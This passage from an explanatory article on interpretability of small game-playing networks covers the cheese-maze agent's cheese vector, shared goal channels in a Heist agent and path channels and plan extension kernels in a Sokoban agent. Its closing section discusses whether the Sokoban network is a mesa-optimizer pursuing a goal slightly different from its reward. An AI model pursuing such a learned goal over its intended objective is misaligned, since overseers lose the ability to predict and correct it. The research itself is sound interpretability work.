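- A swap between mazes with the cheese in the same place usually left the best move unchanged, even though the mouse might have fetched the cheese in one maze and ignored it in the other.
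- At this depth, the pixels of a cheese in a corner can affect only 25 of a map's 256 cells, and those of a cheese in the middle can affect 100. A cell therefore depends on only part of the maze, and the value at the cheese can't reflect a long route to a distant mouse.
- The team took the difference between the activations with and without cheese, which they call the cheese vector, and subtracted it wherever the mouse went in that maze. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. In some mazes it moved exactly as if there were no cheese, but in others it did not. Adding the vector had almost no effect. This makes sense if the network had already detected the cheese, whereas a stronger motivation should have drawn the mouse to it more often.

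A more direct test would be to keep the cheese in one place and change distant walls, so that the mouse fetches it in some mazes and ignores it in others. If channel 55 records the cheese's position, its spot should have the same value in both groups, but if it expresses an attraction, the spot should be stronger where the mouse fetches the cheese. Another test would be to retrain the network with a penalty for touching the cheese. A record of position could stay as it is while later layers learn to steer the mouse away, whereas an attraction should fade or become negative.

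Another commenter suggested subtracting the cheese vector at different depths. Subtracting it from the input pixels erases the cheese. At some later layer, the subtraction should stop having the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the commenter would take that layer as the point where the network has begun to plan its moves.

A separate analysis of the same network found that channel 121 in its last convolutional layer acts more like an instruction to go up than a sign that the cheese is up. Both readings fit the training mazes. In mazes like those, when the channel's cells added up to more than 30, the way to the cheese almost always led up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was outside its usual region and the total was that high, the mouse at a decision square still went up about 95% of the time, although the cheese usually lay in another direction. Setting the channel to zero raised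 the mouse's success rate at finding cheese in the bottom right corner from 40% to 52%.

### Several goals in the same channels

The cheese channels are fairly easy to read, partly because the game has only one kind of object to find. In Heist, a related maze game, the agent collects up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks in front of a gem. A follow-up project trained a network with five convolutional layers to play Heist.

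This network has no object-specific channels like the cheese channels. The researchers put each of the three keys and the gem in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. As the agent walked towards an object, a channel's average activation changed in nearly the same way for every object, with a correlation of about 0.93 in the last convolutional layer.

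Places the agent still has to visit appear as strongly negative regions. When the agent collects a key, the values around the key rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average over the whole map rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. In a greyscale picture with the lowest values darkest, the remaining goals are the dark patches. A picture drawn after ReLU would not show them.

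To check that these regions affect the agent's moves, the researchers used a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm and no locks, so the agent was free to enter any arm. When they set the activations over three arms to zero, the agent went into the fourth every time, regardless of which objects were in the other three. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

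Adding a constant to every activation in the last convolutional layer changed which object the agent took first. Without any edit, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 made it take the green key first 94% of the time. This shift raises the activations to levels that are normal later in the game, when the blue key is gone. Subtracting 5.8 made the agent take the red key first 52% of the time, and nobody knows why.

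The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on these layers to see whether each object had its own feature, encoded in a combination of channels. The autoencoders' features were shared between objects too. This is evidence against superposition as the explanation, though the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on how it was set up. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one small network.

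### A network that plays Sokoban

A cheese map marks one place, but some networks have maps that contain a whole route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found such maps in a network that plays Sokoban, and worked out from its kernels how the route forms in them.

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. The levels in the study have four boxes on a 10×10 board, including a wall around the edge.

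The network, called DRC(3,3), uses a design from Guez and colleagues (2019). It is recurrent, meaning that it keeps some activations from one moment to the next. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and runs through them three times before every move. All 96 maps are the same size as the board. Each layer stores two stacks of maps, c and h, and updates them as follows:

$$c_{\text{new}}=f\,c_{\text{old}}+i\,j,\qquad h=o\,\tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

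The gates f, i, j and o are also stacks of maps. The network computes them with 3×3 kernels from the picture of the board, the neighbouring layer's h and the layer's own previous h. The values of i and o lie between −1 and 1, and those of f and j between 0 and 1. Taufeeque and colleagues read the maps in h, whose values can therefore be negative.

The network learned only from rewards and penalties, and nobody programmed it to plan. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of a harder set. If it processes the first picture for six extra steps before moving, it solves 81.3% of the harder set, which suggests that it uses those steps to improve a plan.

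### Reading the plan from path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them store future moves. They call these path channels. A high value at a square in a box-right channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a box-down channel is high at the first two squares and a box-right channel at the next two. Other path channels do the same for the agent's own steps. (In some channels the sign is reversed, so strongly negative values mark the plan.)

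These maps have one cell for each square of the board, so they don't need enlarging. But many are shifted by a square or two, and the researchers had to correct for this before laying them over the board.

They counted 20 path channels for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first one is finished, and then a short-term channel stores it.

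Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the channels predict moves. AUC is the probability that a channel's activation is higher at a square where the move happens than at one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. Short-term channels predicted moves well up to ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predicted later ones. A few channels that hold only the agent's next move scored close to 100% for that move.

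The researchers also checked that the maps aren't just copies of the board. They tried to reproduce the box channels from the positions of the agent, floor, boxes and targets, and the correlation averaged only 21%. The correlation rose to 66% when they added the future moves.

Next they tested whether the network depends on the information stored in these channels. They erased what a group of channels carried over from the previous step but let those channels recompute their values from the rest of the network.

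| Channels erased | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

In a further test on 10,000 game situations, they edited the maps to make the agent choose a different move from the one it was about to make. For comparison, the table includes probes, simple classifiers that earlier studies trained to predict moves from all the channels together.

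| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The 86.3% for box channels is better evidence that the network follows the plan in its maps than the two top scores are, because the top-scoring channels come just before the output and editing them almost amounts to overriding the move. Agent channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. All these scores are for single moves, so they don't show whether the agent would follow a whole edited route.

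### How kernels extend and prune the plan

The maps show the plan for one level at one moment. To find out how the network makes a plan on any level, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the kernels, which are the same for every level.

The network starts its plan from the image. Its first two layers have no ReLU between them, so the researchers could multiply the layers' weights with those of a gate to get 9×9 kernels that are exact except at the border. Many of these kernels detect boxes, targets or the agent, and activate the path channels beside them. Other kernels, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen each piece of path, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

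A simplified version with invented weights shows how this works. Seven squares lie in a row, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. Let p(s) be the value of the box-right channel at square s. In each round, the new value is

$$p_{\text{new}}(s)=p(s)+p(s-1)+p(s+1)+e(s)$$

and anything above 1 or below −1 is cut back to that limit. The term p(s−1) extends the path forwards, because a box pushed right from one square arrives at the next. The term p(s+1) extends it backwards. The stop signal e(s) is −1 at the target and just behind the box, and 0 elsewhere. The path starts at square 2, where the box is, and at square 6, from which a push to the right puts the box on the target.

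| | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one round | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two pieces meet after two rounds, and the plan stops changing. Without the stop signal, squares 1 and 7 would also turn on, and the plan would push the box past the target. In the real network, the stop signals come from the picture and from channels that mark the targets.

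Kernels that connect one direction's channel to another's, such as box-down to box-right, let a path turn corners. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. If two routes are possible, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

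The extension kernels can also remove a path. Suppose squares 2 to 5 have a value of 1 and square 6 is a wall with a fixed value of −1. With only the backward term, square 5 falls to 0 after one round and to −1 after two. Square 4 reaches −1 after four rounds. After eight, the negative value has reached the box and the path is gone, so a weaker alternative can take its place.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20×20 level. The path growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall and weakened the path at the junction, and the network found the correct route through the other branch. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall.

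They then repeated the test on 512 levels, choosing moments when a path value dropped by more than half right after a neighbouring square's value had been negative. Making that value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is unsurprising, because values in short-term channels also drop when another direction wins.

### Predictions from the weights

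If the kernels work this way, the network should take whichever route connects first, rather than compare the lengths of finished routes. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the maps, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network took the longer route, which had reached the target with higher values. When they left out three squares of the longer route, the network took the shorter one. Normally it takes the shorter route because that route needs fewer rounds to complete. A map of a single ordinary level would not have revealed this, because the shortest route there is usually also the first to connect.

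Studying the weights also led the researchers to a way to make the network solve larger levels without retraining it. The network learned on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its path values fade after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the maps by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares instead of 15×15, and a 40×40 version of the level with the blocked path. (The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for a 40×40 level, but according to the appendix, the plan gets stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

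Four more separately trained networks had similar path channels and extension kernels. Channels counted only if they predicted moves with an AUC above 95%, and on average there were about 27 for boxes and 7 for the agent. All five networks have the same design and play the same game, so other designs may plan differently.

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that this network is a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The path values behave somewhat like ratings of possible moves, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the highest. But the values don't reflect the length of a route, even though the game deducts 0.1 points for every move. The researchers take this to mean that the network has learned a goal that is slightly, and harmlessly, different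 from the one its rewards define. Someone who thinks an optimizer must score complete plans and choose the best could accept all their measurements and still reject the label.

Their explanation of the network is incomplete. They found no clear pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and most individual extension kernels differ from the ideal pattern, often by a shift or an extra square. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. The network also sometimes changes its plan when the agent starts one square further along, even if that makes no difference to the best solution.
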